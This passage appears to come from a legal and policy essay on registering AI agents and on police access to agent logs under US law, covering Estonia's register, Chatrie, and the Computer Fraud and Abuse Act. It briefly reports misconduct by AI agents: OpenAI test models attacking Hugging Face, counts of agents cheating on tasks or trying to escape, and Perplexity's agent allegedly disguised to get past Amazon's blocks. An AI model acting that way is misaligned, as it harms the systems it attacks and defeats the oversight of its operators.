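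The government has since narrowed the plan. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which draws on the Estonian public broadcaster, the first version let both people and companies register several agents. The later draft let only individuals register, with one agent each, until the government had seen how the system worked. The authorities would be able to check the register to see whom an agent was acting for. The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, justified state regulation by pointing out that people give agents their card details to buy flights.

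Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism, calling the draft incomplete and contradictory and warning that it could be dangerous in its existing form. The State Chancellery was the only government body to approve the draft by the deadline, and no ministry did. Estonia's data protection regulator also questioned what an entry in the register could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*.

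Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, raised the most important technical objection, that registration alone does not make an agent secure. Anybody who learns an agent's code can copy it, as thieves copy number plates. To prove that a request comes from the registered agent, the agent has to sign it with a secret key, and Ansper wants that signature to be about as strong as the one on an Estonian identity card. If it is weaker and people give their agents broad powers, a thief who steals the key can do whatever the agent could do, and the register would lead the police to the victim.

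Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia's Code for AI* that the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026 that would put the agent code into the Public Information Act. Parliament has yet to pass it.

Other Estonian work focuses on the organisations that receive an agent's requests. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a project on how a public office can verify an agent's authority, allow only suitable actions and keep a trail. A working group argues in a paper, also covered by ComplexDiscovery, that an agent's limits belong in the systems that receive its actions. This approach would prevent some harms without identifying anyone. If the tax office lets agents prepare a return but never submit one, a faulty agent cannot submit a false return, whoever owns it.

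### China and the United States

China's market regulator released the country's first national standard for connecting agents to one another on 26 June 2026. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) relays the state broadcaster's account of it. The standard has seven parts, including one on identity codes, and sets up a single identity framework for all agents. Its stated aims are secure dealings between agents in different systems and lower costs for companies, which could buy standard components instead of building their own.

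This is a normal purpose for a technical standard, and agents from different companies need some way to recognise each other. The effect on privacy depends on what a code can be traced to. Chinese internet services already have to verify their users' real identities, so a code that can be traced to an account there can usually be traced to a person.

The main American bill is about competition. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It is now before the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would require large online platforms to let users send agents they choose to shop, post or manage accounts, so that the biggest technology companies could not keep rivals' agents out. Agents would connect through a separate channel with its own security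 rules instead of taking over the user's browser, so a platform would know when it was dealing with one.

Senator Mark Warner's office says in its summary of the *AI AGENT Act* that the bill would create a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) registry of "trusted, secure AI agents". Davis Wright Tremaine explains that companies that provide agents would register and certify that they met certain duties, such as loyalty to the user and protection of the user's data. The FTC could remove them from the registry. This registry would be much less intrusive than Estonia's, since the government would hold a list of companies but not of users. An investigator would have to go to the provider to find the person behind an agent.

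But the provider would have a lot to hand over, because the bill would require agents to keep real-time records that others can audit. The bill would also bar providers from using their customers' data for advertising or other unrelated commercial purposes. That is a useful protection against companies, but it does not settle when officials may read the records.

Warner cited the Hugging Face breach in support of his bills. The AI AGENT Act would probably have done little to prevent the attack, because it covers agents that consumers use, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were models under test at OpenAI. His Secure AI Development Act, which would require secure testing of advanced models before release, fits the case much better. Traffic rules in Vollmer's day also followed bad accidents, although Warner drafted the AI AGENT Act before the breach.

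Knowing whose agent made a transaction also does not settle who should pay for a resulting loss. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The bill contains no rule for dividing such losses.

Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, would choose or write the technical rules for how a user grants and withdraws permission, and how a website verifies an agent's identity, registration and actions. Without waiting for Congress, NIST had announced an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026 and asked for comments on how organisations should identify and authorise agents. Its standards are usually voluntary, but they would matter a great deal if a later law required agents to follow them.

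### Who can link an agent to a person

The schemes differ most in how many people or bodies it takes to link an agent to a name. In a split-knowledge design, no single body can make the link, because two registers each hold half of the information and neither half is useful alone.

The arithmetic is simple. Say that Dana is number 4812 in a population of up to 10,000 people. Her device picks a random number from 0 to 9999, for example 7390, and sends it to register A. It adds the two numbers, keeps the last four digits and sends the result to register B. Since 4812 + 7390 = 12,202, register B stores 2202. In general, if *x* is the person's number, *a* is the random number and *N* is the size of the population,

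*b* = (*x* + *a*) mod *N*, and so *x* = (*b* − *a*) mod *N*

where "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*. Register A has only a random number. Register B has 2202, which could belong to anybody, because for every person there is exactly one value of *a* that would have produced it, and all values are equally likely. No amount of computing power helps either register. Together they need one subtraction to find Dana.

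Someone still has to check at the start that 4812 is Dana's number. That step needs care, because an official who sees both her passport and her agent's code could record the two together.

Engineers have already designed something like this for cars. American carmakers and the US Department of Transportation wanted cars to broadcast their position and speed to one another by radio so that they could avoid collisions. Each message needs a digital certificate that other cars can trust, but a permanent certificate would let anyone with a receiver follow the car. In their design, each car receives up to 20 certificates a week and keeps switching between them. One office knows which car asked for certificates but cannot read them, and another office makes them without knowing which car they are for. If a car sends false messages, several offices must cooperate to shut it out.

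| Design | Who can link agent and person | Cost in privacy | Cost in traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own account records | The provider | The provider can see nearly everything the agent does | Victims may not know which provider to ask, and people who run their own agents have none |
| Central register with one code for all purposes, as in the Estonian plan Ilves describes | The register's operator and officials with access | Any two organisations can match their records on the same person | Small, but a copied code points to the wrong person |
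| Third-party register with a different code for each website | The register's operator | The operator may log every check | Websites cannot compare notes on one agent without the operator |
| Two registers with half the information each | Only both together | Smallest, though addresses and payments may still give a name | Slower, and the link disappears if either register loses its half |

A central register is the easiest design for investigators to use, and also the easiest to misuse. One data breach could expose every user, and one employee could look up a former partner, as police officers have done with plate readers. But a central register helps against organised fraud, because its operator can see that one person is behind 5,000 agents on 300 websites. If the records are split between two registers, nobody can see that pattern unless the operators compare them.

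During an attack, a website mainly needs to stop the agent, and it can block the agent's code or ask a register to suspend it without knowing whose it is. A plaintiff or prosecutor needs the owner's name later, when a split system's delay of a few days does little harm. Splitting the knowledge gives less protection if one company owns both registers or one government can give orders to both, so who runs the registers matters as much as the mathematics.

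None of these designs covers an agent whose owner refuses to register it. Hadfield and colleagues write that if banks shut out unapproved agents, the agents may turn to cryptocurrencies, which have no built-in identity checks and no way to reverse a payment. They suggest that AI companies train their agents to refuse such currencies unless a human explicitly tells them otherwise. That may work for companies that cooperate, but a criminal can download an open model and retrain it. The registers would therefore mainly list law-abiding people's agents and miss the ones that worry governments most.

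Detecting some of the harms that Chan and colleagues described in 2024 does not require names. Separately from their ID system, Hadfield and colleagues propose that AI companies publish a quarterly "model deployment card" with totals, such as how often users misused a model, how often agents cheated on tasks or tried to escape, and what people used the models for. The companies already have most of this information. Broken down by type of use, these totals could help reveal a biased hiring agent across hundreds of firms without a record of what any one person's agent had done.

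## Government access to the records of AI agents

Police can use a register to trace an agent's code to Dana's name. The company that runs her agent holds much more, including what she asked for and what the agent did in response. Whether American police need a warrant to read that record depends on which part they want and who holds it. In June 2026, in a case about phones, the Supreme Court strengthened the protection of some records held by companies, but judges have not yet settled how much of an agent's log the ruling covers.

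### What an agent's records hold

Suppose Dana's agent spends the spring helping her manage her diabetes. It buys the monitor, books a specialist in another city, finds a hotel near the clinic, compares health insurance and emails her employer about time off. This leaves records in several places:

| Record | What it could show | Who usually has a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and replies | What Dana wanted and why, including plans she dropped | The AI company, and often her own phone or computer |
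| Messages | Her dealings with her employer and the clinic | Her email provider, the recipients and often the AI company |
| Purchases | What she bought, when and for how much | The shop, her bank and often the AI company |
| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | Which accounts she has, and a way into them | The AI company or a password manager |
| Places | Where she lives, travels and sees a doctor | Travel sites, map services and often the AI company |

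An officer who opens the boot of Dana's car sees what she put there that day, but her agent's log covers months and includes her reasons. A pharmacy bag in the boot shows that she bought a monitor, while the log might show that she asked whether an insurer could refuse her because of her illness. An officer can search the log for a word in seconds, and she may never find out about the search.

Under *Ross*, police searching a car may also look only where the thing they want could be. That limit would do little to protect a log. Evidence of refund fraud could be in any line of Dana's log, so a judge would have to limit the search in other ways, for example to certain dates or one shop.

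Investigators can also misread a log. An agent looking for a hotel might open forty pages that Dana never asked for, and an investigator could mistake the agent's choices for hers.

The Supreme Court has already accepted that the amount of information matters. In *Riley v. California* (2014), it required police to get a warrant before searching the phone of someone they had arrested, although they could search that person's handbag without one. *Riley* protects Dana's phone, but much of her agent's log is on a company's servers, and a weaker rule has long applied to records that companies hold.

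### Bank records and dialled numbers

Under the third-party doctrine, information that a person gives to a company may lose Fourth Amendment protection. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases from the 1970s, and both police investigations began with a vehicle.

In December 1972 a deputy sheriff in Georgia stopped a truck carrying equipment for an illegal still. The investigation led to Mitch Miller, and federal agents used subpoenas to get his cheques and deposit slips from his banks. A subpoena is an order to hand over records, and a prosecutor can usually issue one without showing a judge probable cause. In United States v. Miller (1976), the Supreme Court held that Miller could not object under the Fourth Amendment because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks and taken the risk that they would pass it on.

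A woman in Baltimore began getting threatening phone calls from a man who had robbed her. Police noticed a man in her neighbourhood driving a car like the robber's, traced its number plate to Michael Smith and asked the telephone company to record the numbers he dialled. In Smith v. Maryland (1979), the Court held that recording the numbers was not a search, because Smith had conveyed them to the company by dialling.

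This reasoning was already doubtful, since few people could manage without a bank or a telephone. It had a further problem in *Miller*, because a federal law, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, required banks to keep copies of customers' cheques. The government had ordered the banks to make the records and then argued that Miller had shared them by choice. Congress later added some protection for bank records and dialled numbers, but it did not require a warrant for either.

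The doctrine became much more important when companies began to store people's emails, photographs and movements. In *Carpenter*, police investigating a string of robberies got 127 days of location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone with a court order that required less than probable cause. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a 5–4 majority, held that this was a search and that police needed a warrant, because the records gave a detailed picture of Carpenter's life and he had not really chosen to share them. A phone reports its position to the network whenever it is in use. Roberts called the ruling narrow. It left *Miller* and *Smith* in place and did not decide whether police needed a warrant for less than a week of records.

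### The Midlothian robbery

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court considered shorter periods. On 20 May 2019 a man with a gun took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. According to witnesses and camera footage, he seemed to be talking on a phone, but the police could not identify him. They got a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to give them data on phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. The data came from Location History, a Google service that more than 500 million people had switched on. It recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres.

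The warrant set out three steps:

1. Google gave the police data without names on 19 users who had been inside the circle during the hour around the robbery.
2. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle.
3. The police chose three, and Google named them.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, who had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right afterward.

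The government argued that police had not needed a warrant because two hours of movements revealed too little to count as a search and because Chatrie had chosen to switch on Location History. On 29 June 2026 the justices rejected this argument, six to three.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, answered that two hours are enough to reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. Police who can pick any two hours from a complete record have all of it available to them, so taking only a small part does not limit their power much. As for users' choice, Google had repeatedly prompted people to switch the service on and had warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" without it. Nearly everything people do on a phone also requires them to opt in to something. Kagan concluded that people do not share private information with companies "just by doing the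 ordinary things cell-phone users do".

Justice Neil Gorsuch supplied the sixth vote for a different reason. He thought the location record was Chatrie's property and therefore one of the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects. Google called it "your" information in its terms, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. Gorsuch argued that a driver who gives his keys to a valet still owns the car.

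Justice Samuel Alito, in a dissent that Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett each joined in part, pointed out that *Carpenter* involved far more data and a signal that phone users cannot avoid sending. By contrast, most Google account holders did not use Location History. Alito also thought the ruling would not help Chatrie, because courts normally admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant was faulty. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says he is probably right about that. Since July 2025, Google has kept Location History on users' own devices, so it can no longer answer warrants like this one.

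The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that the second and third steps were invalid because the police chose whom to investigate further without going back to the magistrate. The police had first asked for more data on all 19 users and shortened the list only because Google insisted, so Google set a limit that the judge should have set.

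### Which parts of a log the ruling might protect

Kagan's formal holding covers phone location records, so it protects Dana's agent only as far as judges extend it. When the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) appeared in May, federal courts had apparently not yet decided whether people can reasonably expect privacy in their conversations with chatbots. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, a law firm's account of a 2026 conference panel, also treats the question as open, though the panellists thought that police should generally need a warrant.

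Dana's instructions to her agent have the best claim to protection. Kagan compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. A request to find a diabetes specialist is at least as private as a calendar entry. The EFF, a digital rights group, compares a chat thread to a handwritten diary. The government could reply that AI companies use some customers' conversations to improve their products. But Google also used location data for its own business, including advertising, and the majority still protected it.

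Kagan's reasoning is harder to apply to purchases. She reasoned that people have not truly shared their movements with Google, because they do not want it to look at them. But Dana does want the pharmacy to read her order, so that it can send the monitor. Her bank's record of the payment falls directly under *Miller*, which the Court did not overrule. Police who need a warrant for the agent's log might therefore get much the same facts from the pharmacy and the bank with two subpoenas.

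Alito used this gap against the majority. Card payments are about as hard to avoid as phones and can reveal visits to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, so he asked why location should get more protection. He also asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. This is a good point, but it could just as well be a reason to reconsider *Miller*, which Gorsuch would do. According to NC Criminal Law, *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on applying the doctrine to digital information.

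A judge who wanted to read *Chatrie* narrowly could stress that nearly everyone carries a phone, while agents are still optional. Kagan gave little weight to the argument that Location History is optional, but she was describing something people do on phones, and an agent may run entirely on an office computer. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, notes that many lower courts read *Carpenter* narrowly and expects years of litigation over AI.

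Whether the government needs a warrant for a conversation is separate from whether the conversation is covered by legal privilege, which keeps a client's confidential talks with a lawyer out of court. A federal judge in Manhattan ruled that a defendant's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, were not privileged, according to Best Lawyers. Prosecutors can use such conversations if they obtain them lawfully, but the ruling does not settle how they may obtain them.

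### Warrants, orders and subpoenas

In practice, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects Dana's instructions whatever the Fourth Amendment requires. It controls when companies that carry or store electronic communications may give them to the government. Police can get basic account details, such as a name and address, with a subpoena. They can get other account records with a court order if they show reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant to an investigation. They generally need a warrant to get the contents of a communication.

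Congress wrote the act long before chatbots existed, and its terms don't fit them well. Pfefferkorn argues that prompts and replies are "contents" because courts have for years treated words typed into a search engine or a website's form that way. Those words, like prompts, go to a computer rather than a person. If she is right, the act also covers an agent's instructions. But courts have generally not treated a business as a communications service just because it sells things online, so the act does little to protect the pharmacy's copy of an order.

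Putting these rules together gives a rough guide to what police would need for each part of Dana's record:

| What police want | What they would probably need |
|---|---|
| Her instructions and the agent's replies, from the AI company | A warrant |
| Her name and email address, from the AI company | A subpoena |
| Her phone's past locations, from an app company | A warrant, after *Chatrie* |
| Her order, from the shop | Usually a subpoena |
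| Her card payments, from the bank | Usually a subpoena |
| The copy on her own phone | A warrant, unless she consents |

The first known federal warrant to OpenAI for a user's chats came from Maine. Homeland Security agents there were investigating child exploitation and knew their suspect only by an online username. He had told an undercover investigator about two harmless questions he had asked ChatGPT, including what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. In September 2025 the agents got a warrant that described the account by those questions and ChatGPT's answers. It ordered OpenAI to supply the user's name, account credentials, session history and internet addresses for April 2025.

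This is a reverse search, in which investigators start from something a person did and ask a company who did it. The Maine warrant was about as narrow as a reverse search can be, since few people had asked that question around that date. But a company that can find one account this way can probably also list everyone who asked how to buy abortion pills, or every agent that ordered a certain kind of rucksack. Pfefferkorn urges AI companies to refuse broad requests from the start. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, after it had begun to comply.

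Police have also used ordinary warrants to get the records of known suspects. The FBI used a warrant, which is still sealed, to get one person's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. OpenAI's policy is to hand over what users write only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy, as Pfefferkorn describes it, is vaguer and also mentions subpoenas.

The companies' published counts are small but growing fast. The newest come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, and the earlier ones from OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025 and a report by Anthropic.

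| Government requests | For account details | For prompts and replies | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Government requests to OpenAI for user data rose about elevenfold in eighteen months. More than a tenth of the world's population uses its products every week, so the chance that police will ask about any one user is tiny. The figures include both agents and ordinary chats, and one request can cover several accounts. Companies do not always comply. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of 75 content requests and 146 of 224 requests for account details, while Anthropic disclosed data for 7 of the 20 requests for account details it received.

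### Phones, brokers and reports by companies

Police can avoid the AI company by searching the suspect's own device. In one vandalism case, according to the Congressional Research Service, officers seized a man's phone and said that he gave them the passcode and permission to search it. They found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windscreens. Under *Schneckloth*, officers need not tell a person that he may refuse consent. Consent exposes more when the person uses an AI agent, because the phone may give access to everything the agent has done and to every account it can open.

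The government can also buy the data. The Stored Communications Act bars the companies it covers from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but it lets them sell records other than contents to private buyers, including data brokers, who can resell them to an agency. Critics call this the data-broker loophole. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it was funding purchases of phone location data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for them. *Chatrie* concerned data that police had compelled a company to hand over, so it leaves open whether purchases require a warrant. The contents of Dana's instructions should be safe from such sales unless she consents. Shops that serve agents face fewer restrictions, and a broker could easily sell a list of what thousands of agents bought, with a code for each agent.

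By far the largest flow of information to the police starts with the companies. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, about 160 for every government request it received, though several reports may concern the same person. The centre reviews the reports and sends them to the police. A report can include information about the user and the illegal material itself, according to an earlier OpenAI report on child safety.

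American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it. Other reports depend on company policy. OpenAI (2026) allows disclosure without legal process if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*, Anthropic's 2026 policy lets it share consumers' conversations with police on its own good-faith judgement, but does not apply to business accounts. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government and anyone searching on its behalf, so a company that looks through logs for its own reasons needs no warrant. A company could therefore give the police some records that they would otherwise need a judge's approval to get.

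### Could urgency justify an exception?

In *Carroll*, Taft argued that a car might drive away before officers got a warrant. A prosecutor could make a similar argument about agents, because an agent can empty a bank account in seconds and its owner can delete the log. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024, and the company completed about 98 per cent of them.

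The argument for searching without a warrant is weaker for AI logs than it was for cars, because police can have a log preserved without reading it. The Stored Communications Act lets them tell a company, without a judge's approval, to preserve an account's data for 90 days while they seek a warrant. Anthropic received seven of these requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025.

This also means that the reasoning of *Chambers*, that holding a car until a judge rules could burden its owner as much as searching it immediately, doesn't apply. Preserving a log doesn't stop Dana from using her agent while an officer asks a judge for a warrant, and if the judge refuses, nobody will have read the log.

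Police will sometimes need an agent's records urgently, as in a kidnapping where the agent booked the getaway car. Courts already allow a search without a warrant when there is no time to get one, and Kagan noted that *Chatrie* does not change this. Companies can also disclose data voluntarily in emergencies. The danger is that an exception for urgent cases could expand to cover a whole class of records. The Court expanded the exception for cars in this way, and by the time of *Labron* police no longer had to show any urgency.

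Preservation saves past records but does not stop an agent that is still moving money. To stop it, police need the company or the bank to suspend an account. If the agent runs on its owner's computer, there may be no company to ask. Officers then have to find the computer, but if they have probable cause, they can often seize it and then wait for a warrant.

Freezing data on a large scale is much harder to defend than requesting one suspect's account. In 2025 a federal judge in New York, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing it over copyright wanted them as evidence. *The Surveillance State*, a commentary on the order by the law firm FRB Law, calls forcing a company to preserve everyone's chats a seizure. The objection is reasonable, since police cannot obtain a log that no longer exists.

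### Could regulation justify one?

The second argument comes from *Carney*, in which Chief Justice Burger reasoned that people expect less privacy in cars because the state regulates vehicles closely. Suppose Congress required every agent to have a registered principal, a list of permissions and a log that inspectors could audit. A prosecutor could then argue that people who use agents know about these requirements and so expect less privacy in the logs.

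Past cases give the argument some support. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court let police inspect a vehicle dismantler's yard without a warrant because the trade was closely regulated. Alito cited the case in his *Chatrie* dissent as an example of sensible limits on privacy claims. *Miller* is a closer precedent, because the Court declined to protect records that a law had required the banks to keep.

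But regulating a company is different from regulating its customers. The AI AGENT Act would register the businesses that provide agents, and an inspector checking whether a provider protects its users' data doesn't need to know what Dana asked about her insurance. Phone companies need federal licences for the airwaves they use, but the Court still protected their customers' location records in *Carpenter*.

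The Court has also refused to treat ordinary businesses as closely regulated just because they need licences. Los Angeles required hotels to record guests' names, addresses and number plates and to show the register to any police officer who asked. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the justices ruled five to four that hotels must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review such a demand before they comply. An operator of an agent register could object on the same grounds. But *Patel* protected the hotels, not their guests. If the operator is willing to hand over its records, Dana cannot object on its behalf.

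The argument from regulation is therefore more dangerous than the argument from urgency. Urgency is easily addressed by preserving the records, but a rule that requires agents to keep logs could weaken privacy simply by existing, as the rules on headlights and number plates did. Legislators could prevent most of this by requiring, in the same law, that officials get a warrant to use the logs in a criminal investigation. A judge would then find it hard to conclude that users had been warned to expect less privacy.

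### Bills in Congress

Representatives Thomas Massie and Lauren Boebert introduced the House of Representatives' *Surveillance Accountability Act* (2026) on 23 April. The pending bill would require a warrant, with limited exceptions, for searches that significantly intrude on a person's privacy, and would let people sue over violations. Its warrant rule would extend to records of all kinds. According to Biometric Update's *US bill would require warrants for digital surveillance, biometric searches*, the bill is aimed at data brokers, cloud data, facial recognition and plate readers. It would protect Dana's pharmacy order as well as her instructions, and close the loophole for purchases. The House referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and congress.wiki's *Surveillance Accountability Act* (2026) records no progress since the day it was introduced. The site also warns that vague definitions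 could lead to inconsistent rulings.

Another proposal would lead companies to collect more information about users. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, after parents blamed chatbots for harm to their children. The original bill would require people to have an account to use a chatbot and require companies to verify every user's age, for example from a government identity document. Typing in a date of birth would not be enough.

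The bill's prospects depend partly on a wider dispute over children's safety online. The House passed its own package in June 2026, but a competing Senate measure made the outcome uncertain, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four proposals in August, some covering chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless". Neither vote enacted age checks for chatbots.

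Age checks could protect some children, but they would also make reverse searches more powerful. Today an account may give the police only a nickname and an email address. If companies kept the identity documents they checked, the police could get a user's passport photograph with a warrant that described the user by a single question they had asked about Sherlock Holmes.

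## Broad rules and official choice in the control of AI

Police who can read an AI agent's log still need an offence to look for. Traffic codes gave them one for nearly every driver. Most laws written for AI agents are still drafts, but a computer crime law from the 1980s already covers what agents do on websites, and prosecutors once interpreted it broadly enough to include everyday internet use. Officials also have discretion over the companies that build agents. In 2026 the US government used export controls, procurement law and informal requests to influence which AI models companies could release, and to whom.

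### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids

Congress passed the first version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1984. In *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, Ohm calls it the most important federal law against hacking and notes that its language is broad and open.

A person commits the widest offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtaining information. The computer must be "protected", but the U.S. Code defines that term to include any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, so nearly every computer on the internet qualifies. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for profit or to further another crime or a civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000.

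Companies can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, usually when they have lost at least $5,000 in a year. The same words define the crime and the civil claim, so a judge in a commercial dispute who reads them broadly in a company's favor also makes more conduct criminal.

Congress never defined "authorization". A website's owner can claim that the site's terms of service define it, though few users read those terms and the owner can rewrite them. On that reading, anyone who breaks the terms and obtains information commits a federal crime. Nearly everyone breaks some website's terms, so prosecutors could choose whom to charge, much as a police officer chooses which speeding drivers to stop.

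### The sergeant and the number plate

The Supreme Court largely rejected that reading in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a number plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed him to use the database only for police work. The government argued that he had exceeded his authorised access by searching for a forbidden purpose, and the lower courts upheld his conviction.

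The justices reversed the conviction, six to three. The Act forbids using a computer to obtain information that a person "is not entitled so to obtain", and Justice Amy Coney Barrett's main argument was that "so" means "by using a computer he is authorised to access". The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) gives the example of an employee who is allowed to open Folder Y but not Folder X. He does not break the law by opening Folder Y for a bad reason, but he might break it by opening Folder X. Barrett compared the test to a gate that is either up or down.

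She also argued that the government's reading would attach criminal penalties to a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". Mann's *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* lists some of her examples, such as embellishing an online dating profile and using a false name on Facebook.

In *Whren*, the justices had unanimously rejected a similar complaint about the traffic code, but Whren had asked for a constitutional limit on how police used a clear rule. Van Buren asked them to interpret a federal statute, which they could read narrowly because its wording allowed it. The vagueness of computer law therefore helped users, since a judge can narrow "authorization" much more easily than a rule about signalling before a turn. Barrett also treated the danger to ordinary users as extra support for a result she had already reached from the text, so *Van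 Buren* does not establish that a law is invalid because most people break it.

Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting with Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito, compared the database to land, where someone with permission to enter for one purpose trespasses if he enters for another. This is a sensible view of what Van Buren did. The majority's reading protects millions of users from prosecution, but it also removes a federal penalty for officials who misuse records about them. A policeman who looks up his estranged wife's car in a plate-reader database, as Christopher Goodson did in Florida, probably does not break this federal law if his department gave him a login. Other laws may still apply, and he could lose his job, as Van Buren did.

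In a footnote, Barrett declined to say whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, can make files or systems legally off limits, or whether contracts and policies can too. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employee who plays solitaire at work. He is not liable if his employer merely limits computers to business use, but he might be if the employer bans everyone from opening the "games" folder, even if the folder has no password. Shops that do not want AI agents on their websites face a similar question about whether their terms are enough to bar them.

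### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet. Its AI agent, the Assistant, can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for her. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and used technical measures to block the Assistant. It then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, alleging that Perplexity had disguised the Assistant to get past the blocks.

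On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), she found that Amazon was likely to win because it had refused permission, and that the customers' consent did not change this. She relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), which involved a company that collected Facebook users' data with their agreement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that once Facebook had objected, the company needed permission from both Facebook and the users.

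Chesney's reasoning would have let any website's owner turn an ordinary purchase, made through the customer's own account, into unauthorised access by sending a letter to the maker of the customer's software. Legislators at least wrote the traffic code, whereas here private owners would have decided which access was unlawful.

The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the Act to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court's main point, quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), was that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer was the one accessing Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The judges also applied the rule that courts read an ambiguous criminal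 law in favour of the accused. They worried that on Amazon's reading the customers might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding a crime.

On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider its ruling, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The ruling concerned only the injunction and sent the dispute back to Chesney's court, where the case continues.

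The judges ruled narrowly, relying on the fact that the Assistant runs in a browser on the customer's own computer, so Perplexity does not directly contact Amazon's servers. They did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. They noted in a footnote that Amazon can still control its customers' access through its terms of service.

### What an agent risks by breaking a website's terms

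Suppose the pharmacy where Dana buys her blood-sugar monitor bans AI agents in its terms, and she sends hers anyway. Her legal position depends on what the agent does and where the software runs. The table gives the probable answers in the Ninth Circuit's states. Its first row follows hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn, in which the Ninth Circuit found that collecting public data from a site without a login barrier was not access "without authorization" (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Are Raising New Questions of Fraud and Privacy Liability*, 2026).

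| What the agent does | Probable position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Reads prices on public pages | No offence |
| Buys through Dana's account, using software on her computer | The agent's maker does not "access" the site, and Dana probably commits no offence |
| Makes the same purchase from its maker's servers | Undecided for the maker |
| Gets back in after the pharmacy has closed Dana's account | A real risk for Dana, because the gate is now down |
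| Uses a stranger's password on Dana's instructions | An offence by Dana |
| Uses a stranger's password without her knowledge | Unclear, since the Act requires intent and Dana had none |

In the second row, Dana has still broken a contract. The pharmacy could close her account or sue her, but a lawsuit over a $60 monitor seems unlikely. The Act is therefore a much weaker tool against ordinary users of agents than the traffic code is against drivers.

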